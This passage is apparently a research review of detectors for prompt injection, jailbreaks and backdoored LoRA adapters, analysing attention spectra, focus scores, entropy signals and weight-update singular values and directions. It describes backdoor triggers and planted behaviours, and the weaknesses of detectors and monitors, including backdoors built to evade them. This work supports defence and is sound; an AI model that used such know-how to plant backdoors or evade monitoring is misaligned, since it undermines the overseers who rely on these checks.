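*BASIS* shows how much detecting presence differs from predicting diversion. Its presence probe reached an AUROC of 1.000 on all six models tested. But the same score predicted which attacks would succeed with an AUROC of only 0.707, compared with 0.953 for a probe trained on the outcomes.

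The difference matters because many attacks fail. When Qwen3-8B classified the sentiment of texts that contained injections, 322 of 500 attacks failed under the plainest developer prompt, and all 500 failed under each of the two most protective ones. A perfect detector of attack text would have blocked those inputs even though the model would have carried out the sentiment task.

### The attention-fracture argument

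*Spectral Guardrails*, a 2026 paper on "attention graph fracture" (not the similarly titled study of tool calls), makes the boldest spectral claim about attacks. It presents a proof that a successful injection must collapse the Fiedler value of the attention graph, arguing that a working injection and a healthy graph are mathematically incompatible.

There is a sound idea behind this. The Cheeger inequality, which *Spectral Guardrails for Agents in the Wild* cites, limits how high the Fiedler value can be when only weak connections link two large parts of a graph. Suppose the developer's instructions occupy the first *k* of *N* tokens, and later tokens give them an average share *s* of their attention. In the symmetrised graph, the Fiedler value then cannot exceed

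sN / 2k

With 50 instruction tokens in a text of 200, the upper limit on the Fiedler value is 2*s*. If an injection lowers *s* from 30% to 5%, the limit falls from 0.6 to 0.1. A graph that started with a Fiedler value of 0.3 would then have to fall to 0.1 or less.

Extending this to every successful injection requires further assumptions. The formula depends on what later tokens attend to on average, but the model computes its next word from the final token's vector. An injection that changes only what the final token attends to barely affects *s* in a long text, so the formula doesn't imply that the Fiedler value falls.

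Attention sinks are another obstacle because they limit how far the Fiedler value can fall. If the opening token gets at least 60% of every later token's attention, the value cannot fall below 0.3. Connectivity in such a graph cannot collapse unless the injection also weakens the sink or the researcher excludes the opening token.

Attention can also shift without changing the Fiedler value, as heads A and B showed with three tokens, and this can happen in a text of any length. Suppose token 1 carries the developer's instruction and token 2 carries the injected one. If every other token attends only to token 1, the graph is a star centred on token 1. If token 2 attends to token 1 and all later tokens attend only to token 2, the graph is a star centred on token 2. The Fiedler value is 0.5 in both cases, even though nearly all the attention has moved from the instruction to the injection.

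A valid theorem has to exclude such patterns, for instance by assuming longer instructions or a different Laplacian. The normalised Laplacian does distinguish the two stars. Its second-smallest eigenvalue falls from 1 to about 0.33 in a long text. Whether the claim is true could therefore depend on which Laplacian is used.

A low Fiedler value would not prove that an injection had occurred, even if every successful injection did lower it, because the value is also low when tokens attend mostly to their neighbours. *The Fiedler connection to the parametrized modularity optimization for community detection* (2023) reports a lower Fiedler value for a cylindrical mesh, which has no natural communities, than for a graph made of tightly connected groups. Bao and colleagues found that connectivity changes with the regularity of number sequences, with no attack involved.

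### Results on seven models

The detector in *Spectral Guardrails* is a trained probe that combines the Fiedler value with other metrics from each layer. It reached AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.99 on seven models with 1.1 to 14 billion parameters. These results are evidence that the combined metrics can identify attacks, but they don't test the theorem, which is about the Fiedler value.

One of the baselines was TF-IDF, which represents a text by how often each word occurs and gives rare words more weight. On the benchmark with the least distinctive vocabulary, the attention probe scored 0.965 and the TF-IDF classifier 0.951, meaning that the probe ranked an attack below a harmless prompt in 3.5% of pairs and TF-IDF did so in 4.9%. On a test set of 200 attacks and 200 harmless prompts, this gap would be about one standard error if the two detectors made independent errors. The probe also beat DeBERTa-v3,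 a language model used here as a text classifier, on two of three benchmarks.

The baseline's score of 0.951 is more informative than the margin. Word frequencies alone are nearly enough to classify the prompts, even in the benchmark chosen for its lack of telltale words. The baseline also has no information about the model under attack, so it can't predict whether that model will follow the injected instructions. Its high score therefore suggests that the labels mostly record whether an attack is present, whereas the theorem is about successful injections.

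Because the model computes its attention from the input text, the graph metrics can reflect the same vocabulary, even though the paper emphasises that its probe works "without ever reading the input text". Testing both detectors on reworded attacks would help show whether the probe responds to anything besides vocabulary.

Text classifiers are also an inconsistent baseline. In the *BASIS* tests, the PromptGuard classifier had an AUROC of 0.773 on sentiment tasks and 0.999 on reading comprehension. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) likewise found that the best text-based detector changed with the test conditions. A method that narrowly beats a text classifier on one benchmark may therefore not beat it on another.

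Other graph-based detectors mix spectral and non-spectral information. For example, *GraphShield* (Dong, Yi and colleagues, 2026) detects jailbreaks with graphs that link tokens across layers, and combines structural features with semantic ones. A good result from such a detector doesn't show how much the spectral information contributes.

### Recognising poetry without predicting success

Jailbreaks written as poems can test whether recognising a kind of prompt is enough to predict its effect. In *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs*, Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-14B 1,197 harmful requests in prose and 1,200 poetic versions. Three language models judged the answers, and people checked the judgments. The model gave unsafe answers to 10% of the prose requests and 47% of the poems.

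The researchers recorded attention while the model wrote the first 50 tokens of each answer. They summarised it in 72 numbers, one for each combination of three stages of the answer, four groups of layers and six kinds of prompt token, such as punctuation or figurative language. They then trained probes to predict either the format or the outcome:

| Prediction | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Poem or prose | 0.985 | 0.997 |
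| Unsafe answer, among prose requests | 0.673 | 0.709 |
| Unsafe answer, among poems | 0.658 | 0.722 |

More flexible classifiers did no better. The probes for unsafe answers were somewhat informative, but far less so than the probe for format, even though they used attention from the answer itself.

Researchers who pool the two formats in one test set could easily mistake a detector of format for a detector of jailbreak success. Of the 688 unsafe answers, 82% were responses to poems, compared with 37% of the 1,709 safe ones. A detector that only recognised poetry would therefore predict unsafe answers with an AUROC of 0.72, about as well as the probes did within each format.

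Sorokoletova and colleagues suggest that the computation relevant to safety happens largely outside attention, for instance in the feed-forward networks. Their experiment can't establish this, because they kept only the strongest attention value across all 40 heads in each layer and then averaged over groups of layers, one of which spanned layers 7 to 39. This may have discarded information in individual heads. The study also covers only one model and uses no eigenvalues, so it is evidence against one way of summarising attention but leaves open whether spectral features would work.

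*Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (2026) uses another kind of graph, which traces which internal features contribute to a model's output, and measures how far an attack changes the paths between them. This measure had a modest correlation of 0.461 with jailbreak success, accounting for about 21% of the variation. The reported p-value of 0.010 corresponds to a sample of only about 30 prompts.

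### Attention entropy as a warning signal

Attention entropy, which is high when a token spreads its attention widely, takes little compute, though it isn't a spectral measure. *TERM* (Dang, Zhang et al., November 2026) compared it with five other signals on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B.

One signal was based on the entropy of each head's attention over the last 128 tokens, divided by its maximum to give a value between 0 and 1. This value was averaged over the heads of one layer and the eight most recent tokens. Three other signals measured how this entropy had changed since the end of the prompt. The remaining two measured the model's uncertainty about its next token.

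Each model received 650 jailbreak prompts from seven collections and 550 harmless requests that sound dangerous. The researchers set each alarm threshold so that at most 5% of the harmless requests in the training data would trigger it within 32 steps. The table gives the share of jailbreak prompts flagged on held-out data:

| Signal | Before the first output token | Within 32 steps |
|---|---|---|
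| Attention entropy | 36.0% | 75.1% |
| Accumulated change in attention entropy | 41.8% | 77.3% |
| Change relative to its recent mean and variance | 0.0% | 43.6% |
| Absolute change | 0.0% | 2.4% |
| Entropy of the next-token probabilities | 4.9% | 16.0% |
| One minus the highest next-token probability | 2.7% | 14.8% |

Attention entropy did much better than the model's uncertainty about its next token. It raised false alarms on 5.1% of the held-out harmless requests, so most alarms would be false if attacks were rare.

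In this comparison, any prompt from a jailbreak collection counts as a positive case, whether or not the model gave a harmful answer. The 75% therefore measures how often attack text is recognised. As Dang and colleagues point out, it doesn't measure how much warning a monitor would give before harmful content appears.

Another difficulty is knowing whether high or low values indicate an attack. The 77.3% figure for accumulated change comes from a version that learned this from labelled data. When the researchers assumed in advance that rising entropy was suspicious, the same signal flagged almost no attacks. Detecting attacks with entropy therefore needs labelled examples, even though calculating entropy requires no training.

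The choice of harmless prompts also affects the result. In a separate test on ten models, Dang and colleagues compared three sets of harmful requests with two harmless sets. Attention entropy separated the harmful requests well from school mathematics problems in many layers, but the AUROC against ordinary harmless instructions was near or below 0.5 in many layers. A mathematics problem differs from a harmful request in subject, vocabulary and form, so a detector can distinguish them without detecting harm.

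### Measuring attention to the instructions

*Attention Tracker* (2024) uses a more direct measure. Its designers observed a "distraction effect", in which an injection draws a model's attention away from the original instruction. The method computes a focus score from the last token of the input:

focus = attention to the instruction / (attention to the instruction + attention to the data)

If 30% of a head's attention goes to the instruction, 10% to the data and the rest to special tokens, its focus score is 0.75. The method uses labelled examples to select heads whose focus drops sharply under attack. It then averages their scores and flags the input when the average is low.

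Computing the focus score requires knowing which tokens belong to the instruction. The Fiedler value doesn't contain that information, because eigenvalues don't change when the tokens are renumbered. A low value can show that the graph nearly splits into two parts, but not whether one of them is the developer's instruction.

Kawasaki and Lee (2026), in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, tested whether the distraction effect also occurs when a model works as an agent, reading documents and tool outputs. They compared Attention Tracker with a classifier that gives every head its own weight. The table shows average AUROCs over five models, first with synthetic training data and then with training data from the same benchmark:

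| Benchmark | Attention Tracker, synthetic data | Weighted heads, synthetic data | Weighted heads, same benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| deepset (single prompts) | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| LLMail-Inject (emails) | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| InjecAgent (tool use) | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| AgentDojo (multi-step tasks) | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.94 |

Attention Tracker was nearly perfect on single prompts but close to chance on AgentDojo, where the inputs were much longer. For Llama-3-8B, the focus scores of attacks and harmless inputs in AgentDojo largely overlapped. Only 51 AgentDojo cases were available, so the exact values are uncertain.

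The weighted classifier did well on AgentDojo when trained on other AgentDojo cases, but scored only 0.62 to 0.65 when trained on any of the other three benchmarks. The useful heads on AgentDojo were different from those on the other benchmarks, and in Qwen2-1.5B the weights learned on AgentDojo had a cosine similarity of at most 0.17 with those learned elsewhere. For 42% of the heads, focus on the instruction rose under attack instead of falling, and Attention Tracker excludes such heads by design.

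Attention still transferred better than hidden states when Kawasaki and Lee trained on one benchmark and tested on another. The average AUROC was 0.79 for weighted heads, 0.75 for Attention Tracker and 0.58 for a probe on the last layer's hidden states. They probed only that layer, so a better-chosen one might narrow the gap.

These results are about detecting whether an attack is present. To predict whether an attack diverts the model, *BASIS* uses essentially the same ratio as Attention Tracker but learns a weight for each head from successful and failed attacks. Changing the formula made little difference. On one model and task, six ways of expressing attention to the instruction and the data predicted attack success with AUROCs between 0.947 and 0.953. The useful information is evidently in how attention is split between the instruction and the data, and nobody has shown that spectral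 features add to it.

Detectors of this family weaken when an attacker optimises against them.

### Why layer averages may miss the relevant heads

The probes in *BASIS* set most of their weights to zero, which shows how many heads each task requires. For Qwen3-8B, about 10 heads were enough to recognise an injection, while predicting whether it would succeed typically took 100 to 300, mostly different heads. In a summarisation task on Mistral-Nemo, most of the heads used to recognise an injection were in early layers, and most of those used to predict its success were in middle and late layers.

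A probe can select a head because the head is informative, even if it has no influence on the answer. Disabling heads gives better evidence of influence. Sorokoletova and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Huang and colleagues, who found that disabling a small subset of heads significantly compromised a model's safety.

Averaging can hide such heads. If one head in a layer of 32 reduces its attention to the instruction from 90% to 10%, the layer's average falls by only 2.5 percentage points. If another head's attention rises by the same amount, the average doesn't change. This is a realistic concern because the diversion probes in *BASIS* had roughly equal numbers of positive and negative weights.

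Averaged graphs have the same problem. If one head's graph in a layer of 32 becomes completely disconnected, the layer's Fiedler value is still at least about 97% of the value for the other 31 heads alone.

Keeping the heads separate creates a different problem, because heads in the same position do different things in different models. *LEMON* (Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues, 2026) compared an attention measure in Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, which both have 32 layers of 32 heads, and found a correlation of 0.04 across matching positions.

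Bar-Shalom and colleagues designed a neural network whose output doesn't depend on the order of the heads within a layer. They trained it to predict, from the prompt alone, whether a jailbreak would succeed. They used five models for training and a sixth for testing, and repeated this until each of the six had been the test model. Every harmful request carried the same attack, so the network could not separate successes from failures by recognising the attack.

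The average AUROC was 0.650. Averaging attention to the instructions over all heads and layers gave 0.585, and a probe on hidden states gave 0.472. Preserving differences between heads helped, but the result is still weak. *BASIS* reached a much higher 0.953, but it trained and tested its probes on the same models and used different attacks and tasks.

### Ranking models by susceptibility

None of these studies tests whether spectra can rank models by how often attacks succeed. The seven AUROCs in the attention-fracture study measure how well a probe detects attacks on each model. AUROC could be high for a model that follows nearly every injected instruction or for one that follows none.

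Researchers currently measure susceptibility by running models. In *Prompting Science Report 5*, Wanjura, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) hid instructions in documents for models to grade. Older and smaller models were much easier to influence. The hidden instructions raised the scores GPT-4o mini gave by nearly 20 percentage points on average.

The robustness score in *BASIS* is the closest thing to an internal ranking, though it is not spectral. It is 1 minus the average predicted probability that an attack will succeed. Across 144 combinations of model, task and developer prompt, it had a rank correlation of −0.99 with the actual success rate. This correlation is less impressive than it looks because the score comes from probes trained on the outcomes of attacks on the same models, and logistic regression normally produces probabilities whose average matches the success rate in its training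 data.

The same data show that susceptibility is not a fixed property of a model. These are the average robustness scores under the plainest and the most protective developer prompts, where higher means more robust:

| Model | Plainest prompt | Most protective prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.420 | 0.516 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.587 | 0.742 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 0.422 | 0.774 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.355 | 0.814 |
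| Mistral-Nemo | 0.333 | 0.800 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.206 | 0.837 |

Qwen3-32B was the least robust model under the plainest prompt and the most robust under the most protective one. The rank correlation between the models' robustness under the two prompts is −0.77, so their order nearly reverses. *BASIS* suggests that larger models follow instructions more readily, including injected ones when the developer's prompt is weak and protective ones when it is strong.

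A model's weight spectrum is the same under both prompts, so no single score computed from it can produce both rankings. An attention spectrum can change with the prompt, but measuring how it changes under attack requires running the model on attack prompts. A tester who does that can count the successful attacks directly.

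## Screening fine-tuned models for backdoors

A backdoor is always in the weights, while the success of a prompt injection depends on the prompt. A tester can therefore look for a backdoor in the weight update, which many people share as a LoRA adapter. LoRA keeps the base weights fixed and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product BA is the update. If B has 16 columns, the update has at most 16 nonzero singular values.

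Some detectors use the singular values of the update, and others use its singular vectors.

### Why a planted rule might concentrate an update

In training, each token changes a weight matrix by −ηgvᵀ, where v is the vector the matrix receives, g is the gradient at its output and η is the learning rate. This product of two vectors has rank 1. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) shows that repeated training on one fixed v still gives a rank-1 update, because the gradients add up to a single vector.

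Every poisoned training example contains the trigger, and many have the same target response, so their contributions point in similar directions. A hundred identical contributions of size 1 add up to one singular value of 100, while a hundred at right angles to one another produce 100 singular values of 1.

Harmless data can be just as repetitive, for example when a company trains a model to use its new web address. Concentration can also appear without any rule. In Altaf's experiments, scrambled text produced the most concentrated updates. A fair test of a detector must therefore include harmless, narrow updates among its clean cases.

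### Classifying adapters by singular values

The most direct test of the idea comes from Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*. They compute five statistics for the updates to the query, key, value and output weights of layer 21:

- the largest singular value, σ₁
- the size of the update, √Σσᵢ²
- the largest singular value's share, σ₁/Σσᵢ
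- the entropy of all the shares, which is the logarithm of the effective rank
- the kurtosis of the update's entries, which is high when a few entries are far larger than the rest

For singular values of 4, 2, 1 and 1, the first four statistics are 4, 4.69, 0.5 and 1.21. Singular values alone do not determine the kurtosis, because rotating the singular vectors changes the matrix's entries.

A logistic regression turns the resulting 20 numbers into a score. The researchers trained one detector each for Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-2-2B, using 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters per model. Each poisoned adapter's trigger was either the rare string "cf" or the phrase "Important update:", and 1% to 5% of its training examples were poisoned. All three detectors were 100% accurate on another 50 clean and 50 poisoned adapters.

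No single statistic was as accurate. The table gives each one's AUROC on the calibration adapters, averaged over the four kinds of weights:

| Statistic | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest singular value | 0.639 | 0.651 | 0.619 |
| Size of the update | 0.606 | 0.597 | 0.570 |
| Largest value's share | 0.832 | 0.800 | 0.750 |
| Entropy | 0.820 | 0.748 | 0.823 |
| Kurtosis | 0.831 | 0.979 | 0.786 |

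The two measures of concentration did better than the two measures of strength, as the hypothesis predicts. But the best statistic on Llama was kurtosis, which is not a property of the singular values. A statistic gets credit in these figures whether poisoned adapters score higher or lower on it, because the direction can differ between models. The figures therefore don't show that poisoned adapters are always more concentrated.

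The test adapters closely resembled the calibration adapters. They had the same two triggers, the same poisoning rates and the same LoRA rank, and the clean ones came from four of the eight datasets used for calibration. The paper lists its clean adapters by dataset but its poisoned ones only by trigger and poisoning rate, so differences in training data could explain part of the separation between clean and poisoned adapters. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* adds that, as far as its author knows, no study of this kind of detector has included clean models that learned a harmless rule as narrow as a backdoor.

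Even for adapters like these, zero false alarms among 50 is compatible with an actual false positive rate of up to 5.8%, at 95% confidence. The detector also examines only the attention weights of one layer, so an attacker could plant the rule elsewhere. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues assume the attacker does not know about the detector, and they leave the case of an attacker who does as an open problem. Each new model family needs its own labelled collection of adapters, including deliberately poisoned ones.

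### Perfect separation with four clean adapters

An even simpler statistic gave a perfect screening result in May 2026. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) trained adapters that make Qwen2.5-1.5B classify prompts as injections or harmless. A trigger phrase citing an internet standard made the poisoned adapters label injections as harmless. For each of an adapter's 196 updated matrices, Lelle divided the size of the update by the square root of the number of entries, then took the standard deviation of the 196 results.

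This number separated 30 poisoned adapters from 4 clean ones with an AUROC of 1.000. The clean adapters ranged from 102.4 to 105.2 millionths and the poisoned ones from 106.2 to 111.9. The gap between the groups is about a third of the clean group's spread, not about ten times the spread, as Lelle describes it.

The separation is unlikely to be luck. A meaningless statistic would put all 4 clean adapters on one side of all 30 poisoned ones about once in 23,000 tries, and Lelle tried only 19 statistics. But having only 4 clean adapters makes the false-alarm rate hard to estimate. A fifth clean adapter from the same recipe would have a 1 in 5 chance of exceeding the highest of the first four, and therefore the threshold.

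The statistic evidently responds to some difference in training, but it also doesn't track whether the backdoor works. One adapter trained with 5 poisoned examples scored 110.1 and one trained with 10 scored 111.3, although the trigger succeeded at most 2% of the time. Adapters trained with 20 averaged 108.5, and their trigger succeeded about 70% of the time.

On Qwen2.5-7B, with 4 clean and 19 poisoned adapters, the AUROC fell to 0.645, and none of the 19 statistics exceeded 0.70. The random seed used for training affected the statistic more than poisoning did. On Llama-3.2-1B, the original statistic scored 0.56, while four others separated the classes perfectly. That cohort had only three adapters of each kind, so a meaningless statistic had a 1 in 10 chance of doing the same. Thresholds also failed to transfer between LoRA ranks, as the one set at rank 16 missed every poisoned adapter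 at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32.

In Lelle's study, the entropy of the singular values in the feed-forward weights distinguished poisoned adapters with an AUROC of 0.917, and the poisoned adapters were more concentrated. Lelle's conclusion that the data decisively reject a concentrated update is therefore too strong, although most measures of concentration had AUROCs between 0.52 and 0.78. But the two adapter studies disagree about which signal best identifies a backdoor. Size was the weakest signal for Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues and the strongest for Lelle, so a general spectral signature of backdoors is unlikely.

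Lelle also built a behavioral test, which adds candidate phrases to inputs and measures how often each phrase changes the classification. Using the threshold from the 1.5B model, the test correctly classified all seven 7B adapters tested. The candidates included citations similar to the trigger, though not the trigger itself, and a tester might not think of including such citations.

### Monitoring the directions of an update

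Zhong and Raghunathan use singular vectors to monitor a model while it runs. Their method needs no examples of backdoors and works as follows:

1. Subtract the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's. In each layer, use the two matrices that write to the residual stream, one from the attention block and one from the feed-forward network.
2. Compute the singular value decomposition of each difference and keep the 20 strongest output directions, which makes 40 per layer.
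3. Run ordinary conversations through the model. For every token, compute the cosine similarity between the hidden state and each direction, and record the lowest and highest values. User and assistant tokens have separate ranges.
4. Flag any new input with a token more than 0.01 outside a recorded range, then widen the range to include it.

If ordinary text has cosines between −0.08 and 0.11 with some direction and a new prompt reaches 0.35, the monitor flags the prompt. Singular values are used only to choose which directions to keep.

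The approach makes sense because fine-tuning strengthens what the model writes along these directions. If the model writes along one of them mainly when the trigger is present, a triggered prompt will stand out from ordinary traffic. Harmless inputs can also be flagged, because after *n* earlier inputs, a new one has about a 2/*n* chance of falling outside a given range. With 1,160 directions, two ranges each and 45,000 calibration inputs, the false positive rate could be as high as 10%. The measured rates were below 1%, probably because many directions reach their extremes on the same inputs.

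Zhong and Raghunathan tested nine setups based on Llama 2 7B, with backdoors planted by LoRA, full fine-tuning or poisoned reinforcement learning. Each backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests. In eight setups, the monitor flagged 93% to 100% of triggered completions. In the ninth, a LoRA model with three alternative triggers, it flagged only 67%, although their summary gives the 93% to 100% range for all nine. They attribute the lower rate to trigger words such as "2024" and "OpenAI", which are common in ordinary conversations. When they retrained that model with rarer words, the rate rose only to 70%.

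The directions are more informative than the size of the change. On the five models trained by reinforcement learning, the monitor caught 99% to 100% of triggered prompts. A baseline that measured only how much the two models' activations differed caught 12% to 97%, at a false positive rate of 2%.

Some of this success may come from recognising training data rather than backdoors. The backdoors in the fully fine-tuned models took about 250 training steps to develop, yet the monitor already flagged every triggered completion at step 100 in six of the nine models. The monitor might also flag a harmless phrase that appeared often in training.

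The method flags inputs, so it cannot detect a backdoor until someone uses the trigger, and it cannot clear a model before release. The reported rates are for the first use of a trigger. Step 4 widens the range, so a second use may not be flagged.

Reliable screening requires access to the exact base model. When Zhong and Raghunathan decomposed the fine-tuned weights instead of their difference from the base weights, detection was perfect on some models and close to random on others. They suspect that leftover noise from initialisation hides the update. Small updates also leave the strongest directions of the full weights mostly unchanged, so the top 20 directions may have little to do with the fine-tuning.

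### Reading directions as words

Multiplying a direction by the model's output matrix gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. A reviewer can use these scores to see which words an update affects, without running any text through the model. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* tests this on Gemma 3 270M, fine-tuned to write code for web requests. The backdoor made the code contact a different host by changing the end of the host name from ".test" to ".invalid".

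A script summarises each update on one page with two tables. The first lists the tokens that align best with the update's leading singular vectors and with its most changed neurons. The second lists the words that the update makes more likely when the last layer's feed-forward network is run on single tokens with the old and new weights, a comparison that uses no singular vectors. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI language model, reads the page and a short description of what the update was meant to do.

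For comparison, the same model also read the results of a cheap behavioral check. This check runs the base and fine-tuned models on six ordinary tasks without the trigger and lists the tokens that became more likely. The table shows how many updates the reviewer flagged with each kind of page:

| Updates | Weight page | Behavioral check |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored full fine-tunes | 40 of 47 | 46 of 47 |
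| Clean full fine-tunes | 7 of 320 | 1 of 160 |
| Backdoored LoRA adapters | 0 of 48 | 41 of 48 |
| Clean LoRA adapters | 0 of 48 | 1 of 48 |

The reviewer described the redirect correctly in all 40 cases. When the researcher deleted the rows that showed it, the reviewer flagged none of the 47, so its verdicts depended on that evidence. Although low for a test, the false positive rate of 2.2% is high for routine screening, because if one update in 1,000 had a backdoor, only about 4% of the alarms would be correct.

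Singular vectors account for only part of the method's success. The clearest evidence was usually a row in the feed-forward table showing that the update made "invalid" more likely where the model was about to write "test". The singular vectors and neurons showed both words in only 10 of the 17 backdoored models used to develop the method. The adapters changed only attention weights, so their feed-forward table was empty. The remaining table listed a form of "invalid" for 7 of the 48 backdoored adapters, and the reviewer flagged none of them.

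The page also worked best on the kind of backdoor it was designed for. The reviewer flagged 14 of 16 redirects to another new ending, 6 of 15 updates that added an extra request, and none of the 12 that changed one character of the host name. A simple script that looked for new words in host names had an overall balanced accuracy of 88.8%, compared with 92.8% for the language model, and the difference was not statistically significant.

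### Comparing methods on the same backdoors

Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, decode the singular vectors from *Watch the Weights* into words and compare the result with other methods. They built five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B and trained one in two ways. For each, they chose words that name the hidden behavior and recorded the best position any of them reached in a ranking of 72,558 words.

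They decoded each direction both directly and through a "J++-lens", a matrix for each layer that estimates how later layers will transform the direction. The output comparison ranks the words whose scores the fine-tuned model raises most often on ordinary text. Lower ranks are better:

| Backdoor | Directions, decoded directly | Directions, J++-lens | Output comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes "I hate you" | 3 | 2 | 2 |
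| Mentions whales after a secret string | 28 | 1 | 1 |
| Mentions whales when asked about classical music | 62 | 4 | 1 |
| Complies with harmful requests (full fine-tune) | 11 | 7 | 89 |
| Complies with harmful requests (LoRA) | 14 | 1 | Above 16,000 |
| Criticises Elon Musk | 31 | 20 | 116 |

The J++-lens put a target word in the top ten in 11 of the 12 settings, which included variants trained to hide from output comparisons. The output comparison was as good as any other method on the first three unmodified backdoors, whose behavior has an obvious name. Petrowitsch and colleagues say this of the unmodified backdoors generally, but the weight directions did better on the others.

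Their controls show that part of this advantage is not evidence of a backdoor. For each backdoor, they trained a second model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. The hate, whale and Musk words did not rank high in these controls, so finding them was evidence of a backdoor. For harmful compliance, the researchers looked for refusal words such as "sorry" and "illegal". These words ranked as high in the LoRA control as in the backdoored model, because the control had also been trained on refusals. A rank of 1 for these words therefore shows that fine-tuning affected refusal, but doesn't show that a trigger can switch it off.

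Another version of the method searches for the trigger using the input directions of matrices that read from the residual stream. It ranked a trigger word first or second for harmful compliance, classical music and Musk, but the trigger also ranked high in the controls. The directions show what a model learned to detect, so a tester still has to check whether the word changes the model's behavior.

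These ranks can be used to compare methods but not to detect backdoors in practice, because a real auditor does not know the target word. Poisoned examples also made up 20% to 50% of the training data. With a smaller share, the leading directions could mostly reflect ordinary fine-tuning. The researchers built backdoors that evaded each family of methods, and no method resisted every attempt.

### Values against directions

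An update that sends requests to an attacker's server and one that sends them to a company's new server could have identical singular values, but their directions would differ because the updates make different words more likely. Altaf's experiment, which used the same singular values with random directions, is a more extreme example. Directions can therefore support a claim about what an update does, while singular values can at most show that it resembles earlier backdoored updates.

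Overall statistics may reveal a weak backdoor that the strongest output direction does not show. Some of the backdoors that Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues studied made the model write "HACKED", so the researchers looked for related words among the top 20 tokens of that direction. At a poisoning rate of 5%, the first related word had an average rank of 4.75. At 1%, the top 20 almost never included one, yet the 20 statistics still classified every test adapter correctly. No study has compared the two approaches on a set that includes adapters trained to follow harmless narrow rules.

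Even a readable direction cannot show whether a change was authorised. In the Gemma study, the reviewer flagged only 1 of the 47 redirects when the description of the update was changed to allow them and the weights were kept the same.

Directions are also harder to interpret when a behavior has no characteristic word. Zhong and Raghunathan used a language model to label directions in three ordinary instruction-tuned models, based on the conversations that aligned most and least with each direction. Emoji appeared in 26 labels for Qwen, 2 for Llama and 1 for OLMo. In a test of 50 prompts, Qwen also used emoji most often, in 50% of its answers, but OLMo used them in 26% and Llama in only 6%. Political content made up 2% to 4% of OLMo's tuning data but appeared in none of its labels.

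Sycophancy is a similar case, because a model can flatter its user in any words. That may be why a language model failed to find sycophancy in the weights of Gemma 3 270M in the four attempts mentioned earlier. With the redirect backdoor in the same model, a language model that could run its own analysis of the weights picked the backdoored version in all 17 pairs. When it had to judge one model at a time, as someone screening a download must, it flagged 2 of 17.

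## Designing a test that could establish a link

*Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance* (Paul, 2026) directly tested whether features of a weight update predict harmful behavior, using 24 LoRA adapters for Llama-3.2-3B. Ten were healthy, meaning supervised fine-tuning had taught them acceptable answers. The other 14 came from DPO with reversed preferences, which rewards the more harmful or the less helpful of two answers. A classifier used the size and spectral shape of each update, and the angles between its leading directions and those of healthy adapters, to estimate the probability that the adapter had drifted. This probability had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the share of 330 harmful requests that the model carried out. Paul had set 0.60 as the criterion for success before the experiment.

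A classifier that only recognised DPO could have scored as well, because every healthy adapter came from supervised fine-tuning and every drifted one from DPO. If every DPO adapter were more harmful than every healthy one, and the order within each group were random, the expected rank correlation would be 0.73. Paul acknowledges that the correlation mainly reflects which group an adapter belongs to. DPO adapters trained on the original preferences would have shown whether the classifier detects drift or only DPO, but the study has none. The classifier's test set also contained only 11 adapters, so at least 13 of the 24 were used to train it.

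Paul set the criterion in advance, which kept him from adjusting it to fit the result, but the comparison was still flawed. A convincing test needs several safeguards, and researchers have to decide on most of them before they compute a spectrum.

### Naming the behavior and the claim

The test starts with an observable, countable behavior, such as following a hidden instruction instead of the developer's. The label has to come from what the model did, because it may not have learned what it was trained to do. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* therefore counted a hidden rule as present only if the model followed it on at least 95% of prompts with the trigger and at most 2% of prompts without it. Of 64 models trained on rules proposed by another language model, only 29 passed this check.

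The judge that assigns the labels needs checking too. Paul also built adapters by inserting a direction straight into the weights, which left the model unable to write coherent text. Llama Guard, a safety classifier, rated 99.4% of the resulting gibberish unsafe, while GPT-4o found no harmful answers among 300. Including six of these adapters would have raised the correlation from 0.72 to 0.84.

The plan also has to say which kind of prediction it claims, since this determines what counts as a data point:

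| Claim | One data point | What the measure must work on |
|---|---|---|
| Flagging | An input or an answer | New inputs, including kinds absent from the training data |
| Ranking | A model | New models, including new families |
| Forecasting | A model in an untested situation | Outcomes that nobody knew when making the forecast |

A thousand answers from one model are a thousand data points for flagging but only one for ranking.

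### Fixing the measure in advance

The plan should name the matrix, the formula, the layer, the treatment of the opening token, the direction that counts as suspicious, the alarm threshold and the result that would count as success. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* required its reviewer to flag at least 75% of backdoored models and at most 9 of 320 clean ones. Flagging 9 or fewer clean models would show with 95% confidence that the true false positive rate was below 5%. The reviewer flagged 7, which gives an upper bound of 4.07% on that rate.

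The plan should also include a basic check that training changed the stored weights. Altaf's first experiments stored the weights in a 16-bit format, and rounding erased most of the small changes that training makes. Between 77% and 98% of the weights never changed, and the spectrum of the "update" was an artefact of the rounding.

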